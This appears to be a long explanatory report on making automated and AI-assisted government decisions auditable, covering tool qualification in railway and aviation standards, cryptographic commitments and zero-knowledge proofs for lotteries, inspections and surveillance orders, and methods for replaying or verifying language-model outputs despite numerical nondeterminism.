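Safety standards require more scrutiny of a tool when its errors could do more harm. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, divides tools into three classes, as does its 2023 successor, EN 50716. DO-178C is the main software standard for aircraft. Its companion, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its intended use. There are five qualification levels, and TQL-1 is the strictest. The table shows the levels for software whose failure could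 cause a catastrophe.

| Harm a tool's error could do | Example | Railway class | Aircraft level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the finished software | Text editor for requirements | T1 | None |
| Miss a fault in the software | Solver used to prove safety | T2 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its result also replaces other checks or safeguards |
| Put a fault into the software | Program that generates code | T3 | TQL-1 |

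A solver that searches for unsafe states can miss a fault but can't create one, so it needs less scrutiny than a code generator. Even so, qualifying a modern solver is hard, because its developers keep adding complicated shortcuts to make it faster.

DO-178C requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies the tool's output. A proof checker provides that verification by checking the solver's proof log, so the manufacturer can focus its evidence on the checker, which changes less often than the solver. A rejected proof would delay approval without endangering a train. The manufacturer could also switch to a faster solver without establishing trust in it from scratch.

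The checker still can't catch a mistake in translating the signalling software into logical conditions, such as omitting a set of points. To help catch such mistakes, two teams can write translation programs separately and compare the results. Someone who understands railways also has to check that the list of conflicting routes is complete.

DO-333, which covers the use of mathematical proof in aircraft software, addresses some of these weaknesses. The manufacturer must write the model in a notation with a precise meaning and justify every assumption. It must also show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. The manufacturer must still run some tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about a model can't reveal that the hardware behaves differently.

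Manufacturers normally show this evidence to assessors and safety authorities but do not publish it, so passengers have to trust that the assessors had the full model and ran the check properly. This is weaker than the public check of the television channels, although an independent assessor with the complete proof can establish more than an outsider with a partial public file.

### Conditions for accepting a solver's answer

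An agency should freeze the inputs before running the solver. The FCC froze the station data in its auction system in December 2015, more than three months before bidding began. Electricity operators collect offers before calculating the schedule. A signalling proof applies to one version of the software. If the housing office in the dormitory example let the dean add an incompatible pair after seeing the result, nobody could tell whether the two students were really incompatible or the dean had added the pair to remove a particular student.

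The agency should also publish the problem it is solving, including how it will choose between acceptable answers. The FCC did this in its application procedures, which gave formulas for dividing the freed frequencies among phone companies. The software first maximised the number of companies that received at least two adjacent blocks, then minimised the number of isolated blocks, and then maximised the number of companies whose blocks were all adjacent. Each result became a constraint on the next step, which left the solver fewer arbitrary choices. Where the inputs are confidential, as with electricity offers and signalling designs, the agency can still publish the rules and give the data to an independent reviewer.

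An easy check matters most for the solver answer that could do the most harm if wrong. For the FCC that answer was "yes", which it could test by comparing a list of channels with two files. Railways most need to check a "no", which requires a proof checker. Electricity operators can easily check that a schedule works, but this doesn't justify choosing unit 7 over unit 8.

The rule for timeouts should depend on whom a wrong answer harms. When SATFC timed out, the government might overpay, but the station's owner still got a price they had already accepted. If the housing office treated a timeout as proof that a student could not fit, the student could lose an available place. The office should allow more time or have an official look for a solution, and it should record timeouts separately from cases where the solver proved that the student could not fit.

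The FCC's software processed bids in an order based on prices and broke ties with random numbers. The FCC released those numbers in 2019, so outsiders can check that the software followed them. But they can't tell from the released file alone whether the FCC had fixed the numbers before it saw the bids.

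## Keeping a record that proves the announced rule was followed

The FCC could have removed the doubt about its tie-breaking numbers by publishing, before bidding opened, a short code that committed it to the numbers without revealing them. Anyone could have checked the numbers the FCC released in 2019 against that code. Such codes are easy to produce, but an agency also has to keep everything else that went into the decision.

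### What to keep for each decision

Suppose the woman in the heating allowance example appeals two years after the refusal, because the payroll data credited her with another worker's shift. A reviewer would need a record like this:

```
inputs       claim form and payroll data, exactly as received on 3 March
rule         heating regulation, as in force on 1 January
software     eligibility program 4.2, with its settings
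random seed  none used
output       refused: income £1,540, limit £1,500
official     confirmed the refusal on 5 March; relied on the payroll
             data and did not ask for payslips
```

By then her employer may have corrected the payroll data. If the agency has overwritten the old figure, the program will now grant the allowance, and nobody will be able to tell why it refused her. The record needs version numbers because agencies amend regulations and update programs. Anything else the program reads, such as the time of day or a database entry, is also an input. The official has to write down the reasons for the decision at the time, because re-running the program can't recover them.

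A random seed is the starting number from which a program calculates its "random" numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so a reviewer who has the seed can replay a lottery.

Kroll and colleagues say procedural regularity requires an agency to fix a single rule in advance and record it before knowing whose cases it will decide. A reviewer with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and if a decision involves chance, no interested party may control the random numbers. An ordinary case file may be enough to reproduce a decision, but it can't prove when the agency wrote the file.

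### Making later changes visible

SHA-256 is a standard method for calculating a file's hash, or short fingerprint. Changing even one letter changes the fingerprint, so the one for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the one for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. If an agency gives a court the fingerprint of its rule in January, it can't pass off a different rule as the original in June.

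A plain fingerprint can reveal a short secret. If the agency published the fingerprint of the woman's monthly income, a neighbour could calculate the fingerprint of every amount up to £5,000 and look for the match. A commitment prevents this by mixing a long random key into the calculation. Like a sealed envelope, it stops outsiders from reading the contents and the agency from changing them. To open the commitment, the agency reveals the contents and the key, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

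An agency with thousands of cases can link its records in a chained log, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. If someone alters entry 412, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 413. Updating that stored fingerprint changes entry 413 and breaks its link to entry 414, and so on through the rest of the log. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a log of this kind for decisions about what AI agents may do.

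Someone who controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later one. The agency should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, at the end of each day. A rewritten log would not match the fingerprints the auditor already holds. But the auditor couldn't detect an entry that was false when an official wrote it, or a decision that nobody logged.

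### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor always desirable. It helps tax cheats, leaves doubt about which code the agency ran, and fails for programs that change with use. If a fraud filter adjusts itself after every case, the rule an agency publishes may be out of date within a day.

Publication also fails to prove that the rule was followed when a program relies on chance. Suppose the program flips a weighted coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. Tails is unlikely but allowed, so nobody can prove that a particular tails was improper. An official could rerun the program until it gave the desired result. Repeated drawings of balls from a tumbler would take weeks, but a computer can make millions of attempts in minutes.

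The data are often private too. The agency could let each person check only their own case, but someone it had wrongly favoured would have no reason to complain.

These arguments are strong for tax inspections and lotteries but weak for most benefits. People need to know the income limit to decide whether to apply, and publication lets lawyers compare the rule with the statute. An agency should publish its rule where it can and use commitments for whatever has to stay private, usually people's data.

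### Proving that a secret rule was followed

A tax authority that uses a secret program to choose returns for inspection could apply the scheme that Kroll and colleagues propose:

1. Before the filing season, it publishes a commitment to the program. It then can't tailor the program to a particular person's return.
2. When a return arrives, it publishes a commitment to the contents.
3. It tells the taxpayer the outcome. It publishes only a commitment to the outcome, because being inspected is itself a private matter.
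4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed return, gives the committed outcome.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose Ann wants to convince Ben that she has solved a sudoku, but doesn't want to show him the solution. On each square she places three cards with that square's digit, face up where the puzzle prints the digit and face down elsewhere. Ben randomly assigns each square's three cards to the piles for its row, column and box, one card to each. He turns all the cards face down, shuffles each of the 27 piles and then looks at the cards. If every pile contains the digits one to nine, the solution is probably valid, but the shuffling has hidden which square each digit came from.

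If Ann had no solution, she could pass only by putting cards with different digits on the same square, and Ben, choosing at random, would catch her at least two times in three. They can repeat the test until her chance of cheating undetected is tiny. Software does something similar by turning each step of a program into a condition on hidden numbers and proving that all the conditions hold.

A taxpayer could check the proof for her own return and confirm that the authority had used the same committed program for everyone else. If she sued, a court could order the authority to open the commitments. The court could then check that the documents the authority handed over were the originals.

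With commitments alone, the authority could still cheat by committing to a meaningless file or destroying the key that opens the commitment. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then punish the authority and assume the worst about the missing contents. The zero-knowledge proof rules out the meaningless file, because the authority needs a working program and a return to produce the proof. The authority could still lose the key afterwards.

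The same technique can prove facts about the program itself, such as that it never uses a person's religion. It can be too slow for some programs, and language models are especially demanding (discussed in the section on proving which model produced an output).

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Edward Felten, who wrote *Accountable Algorithms* with Kroll and colleagues, describes an airport that searches everyone on a secret list and a random 5% of everyone else. The airport could prove to a traveller that the search followed the rule without revealing whether the list or chance had led to it. A traveller listed by mistake would also get a valid proof, and would never learn that there was a mistake to contest.

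### The visa lottery

The US diversity visa lottery offers up to 55,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that have sent few immigrants (National Law Review, *2027 Diversity Visa Lottery Remains on Hold After Ninth Circuit Stay*, 2026). The State Department puts the entrants from each region in random order and selects from the top of each list. In 2011 it cancelled a draw after about 22,000 people had learned they had won (IEEE Spectrum, *US State Department Diversity Lottery Fiasco Root Causes Explained*). The department's *Important Notice Regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* said the results were not "a fair, random selection" and announced a new draw from the original entries.

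The cause was a new program, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011). The office responsible had successfully used a commercial statistics package for years, but in November 2010 it decided to have a contractor write a replacement. A coding error made the new program heavily favour people who had entered on the first two days. The contractor had tested only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total was correct. The same company wrote, tested and ran the program, and the office's independent testing team took no part.

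Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs would not have caught this error. The department could have committed to the faulty program, run it, and published a valid proof that the program had selected those winners. Comparing the winners' entry dates with everyone else's would have exposed the problem quickly. Kroll and colleagues therefore include an audit of whether the committed code follows the statute in their proposed redesign of the lottery.

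The redesign is more useful against suspicions of favouritism. Some entrants suspect that the US government picks people it likes, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the winners secretly worked for it. According to reports that Kroll and colleagues examined, the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could replay the draw. The department can't publish the entrants' names, because many don't want anyone to know they applied. Publishing numbers instead would let an insider wait for the draw and then assign a winning number to a friend.

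Under the redesign, the department would publish a commitment to the program well in advance and a commitment to every application before the draw. It could make the random seed from three inputs: a number drawn at a public ceremony, a number it had committed to before applications opened, and a fingerprint of each application. It would then prove that the program, the applications and the seed produced the announced result.

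An insider could still add entries for people who don't exist and, if one of them won, give the place to someone else. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out, though research on secure voting offers methods for addressing it. A rule that took effect in April 2026 requires most entrants to give passport details, which may help auditors spot invented entries.

A verifiable draw does not help people whom the department never allows to enter. On 2 November 2026, registration for the 2027 lottery was still closed. A district court had ordered the department to open it, but an appeals court suspended the order. *Green card update* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the appeals court thought the law firm behind the case was unlikely to be among those the visa statute protects, and that a would-be entrant has since sued.

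### Drawing 50 files from 1,000

Suppose a labour inspectorate has reports from 1,000 firms and enough staff to check 50. The firms shouldn't be able to predict which reports it will check, but afterwards they should be able to confirm that nobody singled them out. The inspectorate can adapt a method that Felten described for airport searches in 2012, before his article with Kroll and colleagues:

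1. It numbers the reports from 1 to 1,000 and publishes a commitment to the numbered list.
2. It picks a secret number, say 738,201, and publishes a commitment to it.
3. Officials draw numbered balls in public, which give 415,926.
4. The inspectorate adds the two numbers to get 1,154,127. For each report, it calculates the hash of this total together with the report's number. It sorts the 1,000 fingerprints and checks the reports with the 50 lowest.
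5. After the inspections, it opens both commitments. Anyone can repeat the calculation and should get the same 50 reports.

In practice the secret number has to be much longer. If there were only a million possibilities, five inspected firms could work together to try every number, and probably only the right number would select all five firms. They could then work out which other firms the inspectorate was about to visit.

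Without the public draw, the inspectorate could try different secret numbers until it liked the list. Getting three particular firms selected would take about 8,500 attempts on average, which a laptop could run in seconds. With the draw, the inspectorate has to fix its number before it sees the balls, so it can't steer the total. If it swapped one firm for another afterwards, anyone who repeated the calculation would notice.

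The inspectorate could still cheat by leaving a friend's report out of the pool, since the draw from the remaining reports would pass every check. In a visa lottery, entrants who could check the committed list would complain if their entry was missing. A firm that escapes inspection won't complain, so an auditor has to compare the pool with an outside source such as the business register. The inspectorate could also list an enemy's report twice, which would raise its chance of selection from 5% to almost 10%. An auditor can find duplicates by searching the list once the inspectorate has opened it.

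An insider who knows the secret number can work out the list as soon as the balls are drawn, and could warn a firm on it. If the inspectorate disliked the list, it could claim to have lost the secret number and start again, so it should have to leave a sealed copy of the number with a court before the draw. The method also does not show how carefully the inspectors read each of the 50 reports.

Someone could also rig the public draw. Kroll and colleagues mention weighted dice and balls chilled in a freezer so that a helper can feel which ones to pick. They cite an employee of a US lottery association who was convicted of installing software on the computer that drew its winning numbers. They recommend combining random numbers from several sources. The total is unpredictable if at least one source is honest and everyone fixes their number before seeing the others'.

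### Secret surveillance orders

Unlike a firm that is inspected, a person under electronic surveillance may never find out. US judges can order technology companies to give the police a user's data, and they often seal the order and forbid the company to tell the user. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often forget to unseal orders when the seal expires, and people can't appeal against an order they don't know about. The paper also cites the 2016 arrest of a Brooklyn prosecutor for forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest.

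In Frankle and colleagues' proposed design, the judge posts a commitment to each order on a public log that nobody can edit, along with the date the seal expires. The police post a commitment to their request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. A prosecutor who forged an order couldn't produce a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment. When a seal expires, anyone can see that and ask the court to open the order. If linking a request to one order would reveal too much, the police can instead prove that it matches one of the past month's orders without revealing which.

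The courts could also publish totals without any judge revealing an individual figure. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 4. Each splits the figure into three numbers and sends one to each of three higher courts:

| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 52 | −81 | 36 | 7 |
| Second judge | −20 | 63 | −39 | 4 |
| Sum | 32 | −18 | −3 | 11 |

Each court publishes only its sum, and the three sums add up to 11. The real design uses twelve courts and a form of arithmetic in which someone who sees any eleven of a judge's twelve numbers learns nothing about that judge's figure. The courts can also use it to answer more complicated questions, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times. Frankle and colleagues built a version that could handle hundreds of judges.

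Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology can't force people to log what they do. If the police send a company a different request from the one they logged, the company can report them. If both agree to log nothing, the public won't know. The researchers rely on judges to demand the log entries when prosecutors use the data as evidence, but the police may use some data only as a lead and never bring it to court. The proofs also show only that a request matched an order, so they can't reveal that a judge approved surveillance on flimsy grounds.

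### Which prompts and outputs US agencies must keep

A sealed court order at least stays on file, but when an official asks a chatbot to summarise a medical file, the agency may not keep a copy of the question or the answer. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains when US federal agencies must keep such copies.

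Under National Archives guidance, using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt is likely to be a record if staff save it in an agency system and either circulate it or use it for official purposes beyond their own convenience. An output is likely to be one if they save it in an agency system and use it for official business. A saved summary that an official relied on to refuse a disability claim would probably qualify. A summary left in the vendor's chat history might not, because the National Archives does not necessarily consider material "received" by the agency when a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains it. A log of what staff typed becomes a record if, for example, the agency uses it in an investigation, but not merely because the AI system retains it. Off-the-shelf commercial models are not records, so the guidance does not require an agency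 to preserve such a model, even one used in a decision.

Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" records, which staff use to create a later record, once the later record exists. An agency could argue that the AI summary was only a step towards the decision letter, and delete it on the day it sent the letter. The claimant could reply that agencies' record policies must protect the legal rights of people affected by their decisions. Under the guidance, each agency makes the initial judgement. The guidance does not set policy on evidence in litigation.

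An auditor who arrives two years later may therefore find the decision letter but not the prompt, the summary or the name of the model, even though nobody broke the rules. Auditors should ask what staff save, and when they delete it, while the tool is still new. The agency can also do more than the minimum by automatically saving the prompt, output and model version with each case until the time for appeal has passed, and by downloading the audit trail that GSA's contract clause requires vendors to provide. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that requires staff to keep the prompts they use to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, in case the agency later has to account for the search.

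If the agency has to delete a summary for privacy reasons, it can keep the commitment in its log. An auditor could then confirm that the agency had logged a file on the recorded date and check any surviving copy against the commitment, but couldn't recover the text from the commitment itself.

### A perfect record of a bad rule

Critics can reasonably object that a perfect log of a bad rule proves little. Robodebt's averaging formula could have passed every check described here. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the organisation to make sure its policy is right. A proof could even do harm if an agency told people it had "cryptographically verified" their refusals and they took this to mean the refusals were correct.

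A good record makes a bad rule easier to challenge. In the heating case, with a valid proof that nobody had changed the program for her case, the woman's lawyer could concentrate on whether the regulation may lawfully count her son's wages and whether the payroll data are right. If a court then struck down the regulation, the agency couldn't claim to have used a different one, and its records would identify the other households it had refused.

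But a commitment also lets the agency keep the rule secret. If it does, the SyRI ruling suggests that the agency should have to show the rule to an independent reviewer before using it on anyone.

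## Re-running a learned model when its output does not repeat

Suppose an agency refuses a disability claim and keeps the medical file, the prompt, the name of the language model and the summary that the official relied on. An auditor sends the same file and prompt to the same model. The original summary described the claimant's back pain as "mild", but the new one describes it as "moderate". The difference could be due to chance, or the vendor could have changed the model, or someone could have edited the summary. With a rule program or a simple statistical score, the auditor could at least rule out chance.

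### Why a second run may differ

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, say 60% for "mild" and 35% for "moderate", and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures an auditor can repeat the draw only with the original random seed. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), users may not be able to set the temperature on some of the newest models.

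Replies can differ even at temperature zero, because computers round. The order of addition affects the result:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20  =  0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20)  =  0.1
```

Writing out 10^20 + 0.1 takes 22 digits, but a computer normally keeps about 16, so it drops the 0.1. Language models often use numbers with only two or three significant digits and add up thousands of them for each token.

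The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a model answering the same question twice. At one point, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software chose a different word. In each run, the model then generated the rest of the answer based on the word chosen.

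The order of addition changes mainly because server load varies. Vendors run models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and process several users' requests together in a batch. To keep the chip busy, the software divides up the work differently for different batch sizes. It might calculate (a + b) + (c + d) for a single request but add the four numbers one after another in a larger batch. A claimant's summary may therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

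*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes differing replies to the same prompt mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests processed together, which can alter the order in which the chip adds numbers. Many engineers had blamed parts of the chip finishing in an unpredictable order, but this is rarely the cause, since a GPU that repeats the same multiplication gets exactly the same result. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add in the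 same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often changing the batch size changes a token when the preceding text is identical. For two small Llama models, the rate was between 0.32% and 0.59%. At a rate of 0.5%, if every token were equally at risk, a 500-token summary would stay the same about one time in twelve.

In practice, the risk is concentrated in close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on several types of chip and found that rounding shifted a token's probability noticeably when that probability was between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it was near 0 or 1. If an agency stored these probabilities with each summary, an auditor could see from a single run whether "mild" had been a close call.

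Changing the hardware also changes the rounding. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, removed nearly all the variation. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that outputs also diverge when only the software running the model differs.

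Vendors can change results without telling anyone, and sometimes without knowing it themselves. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The bug systematically prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts produced Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version on a rough measure of how the model used software tools.

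A different date can be enough to change a model's output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the model's hidden instructions. In tests that spanned two days, the change of date alone made the output diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts. An auditor who copied only the official's question would miss the date. If the vendor has retired the model by the time of the appeal, the auditor can't re-run it at all.

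### Making the output repeat

The simplest solution is to run an open-weight model on the agency's own machine, one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* observed that a local model run this way, with a fixed seed, replays exactly. But handling one request at a time wastes much of the machine's capacity, so researchers have looked for ways to get repeatable replies from shared servers.

Thinking Machines' method slowed models considerably. Generating 1,000 short replies with a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after one improvement. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and found that its repeatable mode processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown also affected people who didn't need repeatable replies. When one request in a batch of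 11 required them, the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens per second to 415.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and checks them afterwards. Suppose it generates "mild pain in the lower back" in a busy batch. Before showing this to the user, the system replays the tokens in a group of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same every time. If the replay gives the same tokens, the system releases them. If it gives "moderate" instead of "mild", the system keeps the text before that word, replaces "mild" with "moderate", discards everything after it and continues from there. The system also replaces the model's stored calculations with those from the replay, because hidden rounding differences could otherwise change a later word.

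Replaying is fast because a model can process many existing tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed a repeatable reply, it regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It handled 15–324% more work than methods that force one order of addition on all batch sizes, but it guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software versions. Cooper and colleagues obtained identical results across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but only for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work, so other parts of the calculation could still differ.

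A benefits agency can probably accept these costs. Even if a repeatable summary took twice as much computing, the added expense would be small compared with what the agency pays the official to read it. A vendor with millions of other customers has less reason to offer repeatable output, so the agency would have to ask for it.

An operator may also be able to repeat a reply without slowing the model down. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard software gave identical results when the hardware, software, weights and batch size were all the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software let parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. If the operator records these conditions, including the batch size at each step, an auditor can recreate the calculation later.

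The auditor may not need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced every intermediate value in tests on the main components of a small model. It doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Most leading models use this design. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces GPU matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

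### Checking a reply token by token

An auditor often does not know the batch sizes or have matching hardware. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR that tolerates small differences in rounding. To use it, the auditor needs the prompt, the reply, the settings, the random seed and a trusted copy of the model.

Most modern software for running models makes its random choice by giving each candidate token a rating, adding a random number to each rating and taking the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so the auditor can add the same ones. Suppose the summary has reached the word that describes the claimant's pain, and the temperature is 1. With invented figures, the auditor's copy might calculate:

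| Token | Model's rating | Random number | Total | Gap to the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 2.00 | +0.10 | 2.10 | 0.03 |
| moderate | 1.83 | +0.30 | 2.13 | 0 |
| severe | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 1.83 |

The auditor's copy picks "moderate". The token in the recorded summary is scored by its gap from that pick, so "moderate" would score 0, "mild" 0.03 and "severe" 1.83. Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.03, but 1.83 would be much harder to explain. Very large scores are capped so that one unusual token can't dominate the result.

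The auditor then checks the next token, using the recorded text up to that point even where the copy would have chosen a different token, so a single harmless difference doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. The copy can also process the whole reply in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again.

Finally, the auditor averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the correct model on trusted machines, which may include several acceptable types of GPU, to see how high the average gets from rounding alone. Karvonen and colleagues focused on thresholds that would wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest batches.

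The researchers tested the method on three open-weight models. When the provider ran the correct model, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers then compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each, which a vendor might do to save money. When they compared 300 tokens from the correct model with 300 from a compressed one, the compressed model had the higher average score more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes, such as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

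An auditor might therefore detect heavy compression from one summary, but would have to pool several claimants' summaries to detect a subtler change. The result would apply to the whole batch and not to any one claimant. An average also wouldn't reveal a single edited word, so the auditor should also look at the highest individual scores. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, only about one token in 10,000 scored above 1.9.

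Differing hardware makes small deviations harder to detect. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold using honest runs on two types of GPU. The honest scores varied so much that the standard average no longer reliably showed when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change. Giving more weight to rare, large scores helped detect one of the faults that the average had missed.

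Honest runs of the same model with different software scored about as badly as runs with the compressed working memory. An auditor has to decide in advance whether such differences are acceptable, because that can't be determined from the scores.

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues also used the method on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. They sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. One company's replies were close to the uncompressed reference, and another's were consistent with the compression it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older template for the hidden instructions, which probably explained much of the difference. A high score is therefore a reason to ask the vendor what it changed, but it doesn't prove that the model got worse. A dishonest vendor could also run the proper model only for requests at temperature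 zero, so an agency should test the settings its officials use.

If the vendor won't share seeds, an auditor with a copy of the model can use it to measure how improbable the recorded text is. To detect some changes, such as compression, this method needs five to ten times as many samples as a check that uses the seeds. A cheating vendor can also defeat it by running a compressed model at a slightly different temperature.

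### What the agency has to keep

For each summary, the agency would need a fuller record than for a rule program:

```
prompt       full text sent to the model, including hidden
             instructions and the date
settings     temperature, limits on token choice, random seed
reply        every token, before anyone edited the text
model        exact weights as used, including any compression
hardware     type and number of GPUs, and how they shared the work
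software     version of every program and library involved
batch size   number of requests processed together at each step
```

Token-DiFR needs the first four entries, though knowing the hardware and software makes it more sensitive. An exact replay needs all seven, plus the lengths of the other requests if the server mixed prompt processing with reply generation.

Keeping the weights of an open model is fairly easy. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and one with 235 billion takes up 470 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The National Archives doesn't require US agencies to preserve commercial models, so an agency has to choose to save the weights itself before the model disappears from the vendor's site.

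The agency also needs a reference machine, a computer with a recorded configuration that nobody updates without creating a new version. When it launches the tool, the agency should collect the honest runs needed to set the threshold. Two years later the original type of GPU may be hard to find, and without it nobody could measure how much of a difference was due to rounding. Running a fixed set of test prompts weekly would also reveal changes in the live system while officials could still correct the affected cases.

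The vendor of a closed model won't normally hand over the weights, and outsiders can't use Token-DiFR without them. The agency depends on its contract to keep the old version available for appeals. The contract should freeze the hidden instructions and the software as well as the weights, since changing any of them can change the reply. The vendor could run the check itself, but a claimant might reasonably want someone else to run it. An independent laboratory could hold a copy under a confidentiality agreement and report only the scores.

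### When the vendor offers none of this

If the vendor provides no seed, frozen version or access to the weights, the agency can still log what it sent and received. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that stores a hash of every prompt and response, because its developers could not guarantee identical output from outside vendors. Such a log can reveal later edits if an outsider holds a copy of the hashes, but it can't show which model produced a response. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs can help show that, but they require the vendor's cooperation.

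While the model is still available, the auditor can send the same prompt 100 times and count how often the important facts change. *Causal Agent Replay* takes a similar approach, reporting how often replays match instead of claiming that they are identical. If 40 of the 100 summaries leave out the claimant's second operation, the agency has a problem whichever version of the model produced the original. But if all 100 mention it and the original does not, the auditor can't tell whether the omission was a rare error or the vendor has since changed the model.

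The auditor can always compare the summary with the medical file. This is slow, but it is the only one of these checks that directly tests whether the summary is true.

### Whether the wording has to repeat

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose deciding beforehand which properties of a result matter to the next step and letting everything else vary. A fixed check then accepts or rejects each result before anyone relies on it. They argue that asking whether two runs give identical text is the wrong starting point. Their example is regulated software development, where two versions of a program may be written differently but do the same job.

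Some evidence suggests that a model's wording can change without affecting its answer. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested a common way of speeding up a model on 77 multiple-choice questions. Processing four tokens together instead of one changed the text of 60 replies. In 52 of those, both versions clearly stated an answer, and the two answers always matched. Another change to the calculation altered 2 of 53 answers.

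The same test shows that a stable answer may still be wrong. Both versions stated an answer to 66 questions, and the model got only 22 of these right in either version. An auditor who re-ran the other 44 would have reproduced the same mistakes.

For a disability claim, the agency could follow Mandl and colleagues by listing the facts that are legally relevant, such as diagnoses, dates of treatment and how far the claimant can walk. The model would have to give a page reference for each fact, and a program would reject any summary that lacked one. Two summaries with the same facts would count as equivalent. This standard is sensible where the law requires definite facts, and it is easier to meet than a requirement to reproduce every word. It works less well if the official reads a free-form summary, because summaries that say "mild" and "moderate" might both pass the check but lead to different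 decisions. Mandl and colleagues accept that different runs can produce different acceptable results, and suggest comparing several runs or adding human review where the stakes are high.

Token-by-token checks are still useful under their argument because they can reveal that a vendor has substituted a cheaper model, even if the first few summaries look fine.

A fixed seed can make an arbitrary result look reliable. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim with 70 of 100 seeds and granting it with the other 30. If the agency always uses the same seed, every replay may give the same refusal, and the claimant will never learn that a different seed would have changed the recommendation. An auditor should therefore rerun the model with the original seed to check the record, then try other seeds to see whether the legally relevant result changes. If it does, an official should decide the claim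 from the medical file.

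## Proving which model produced an output

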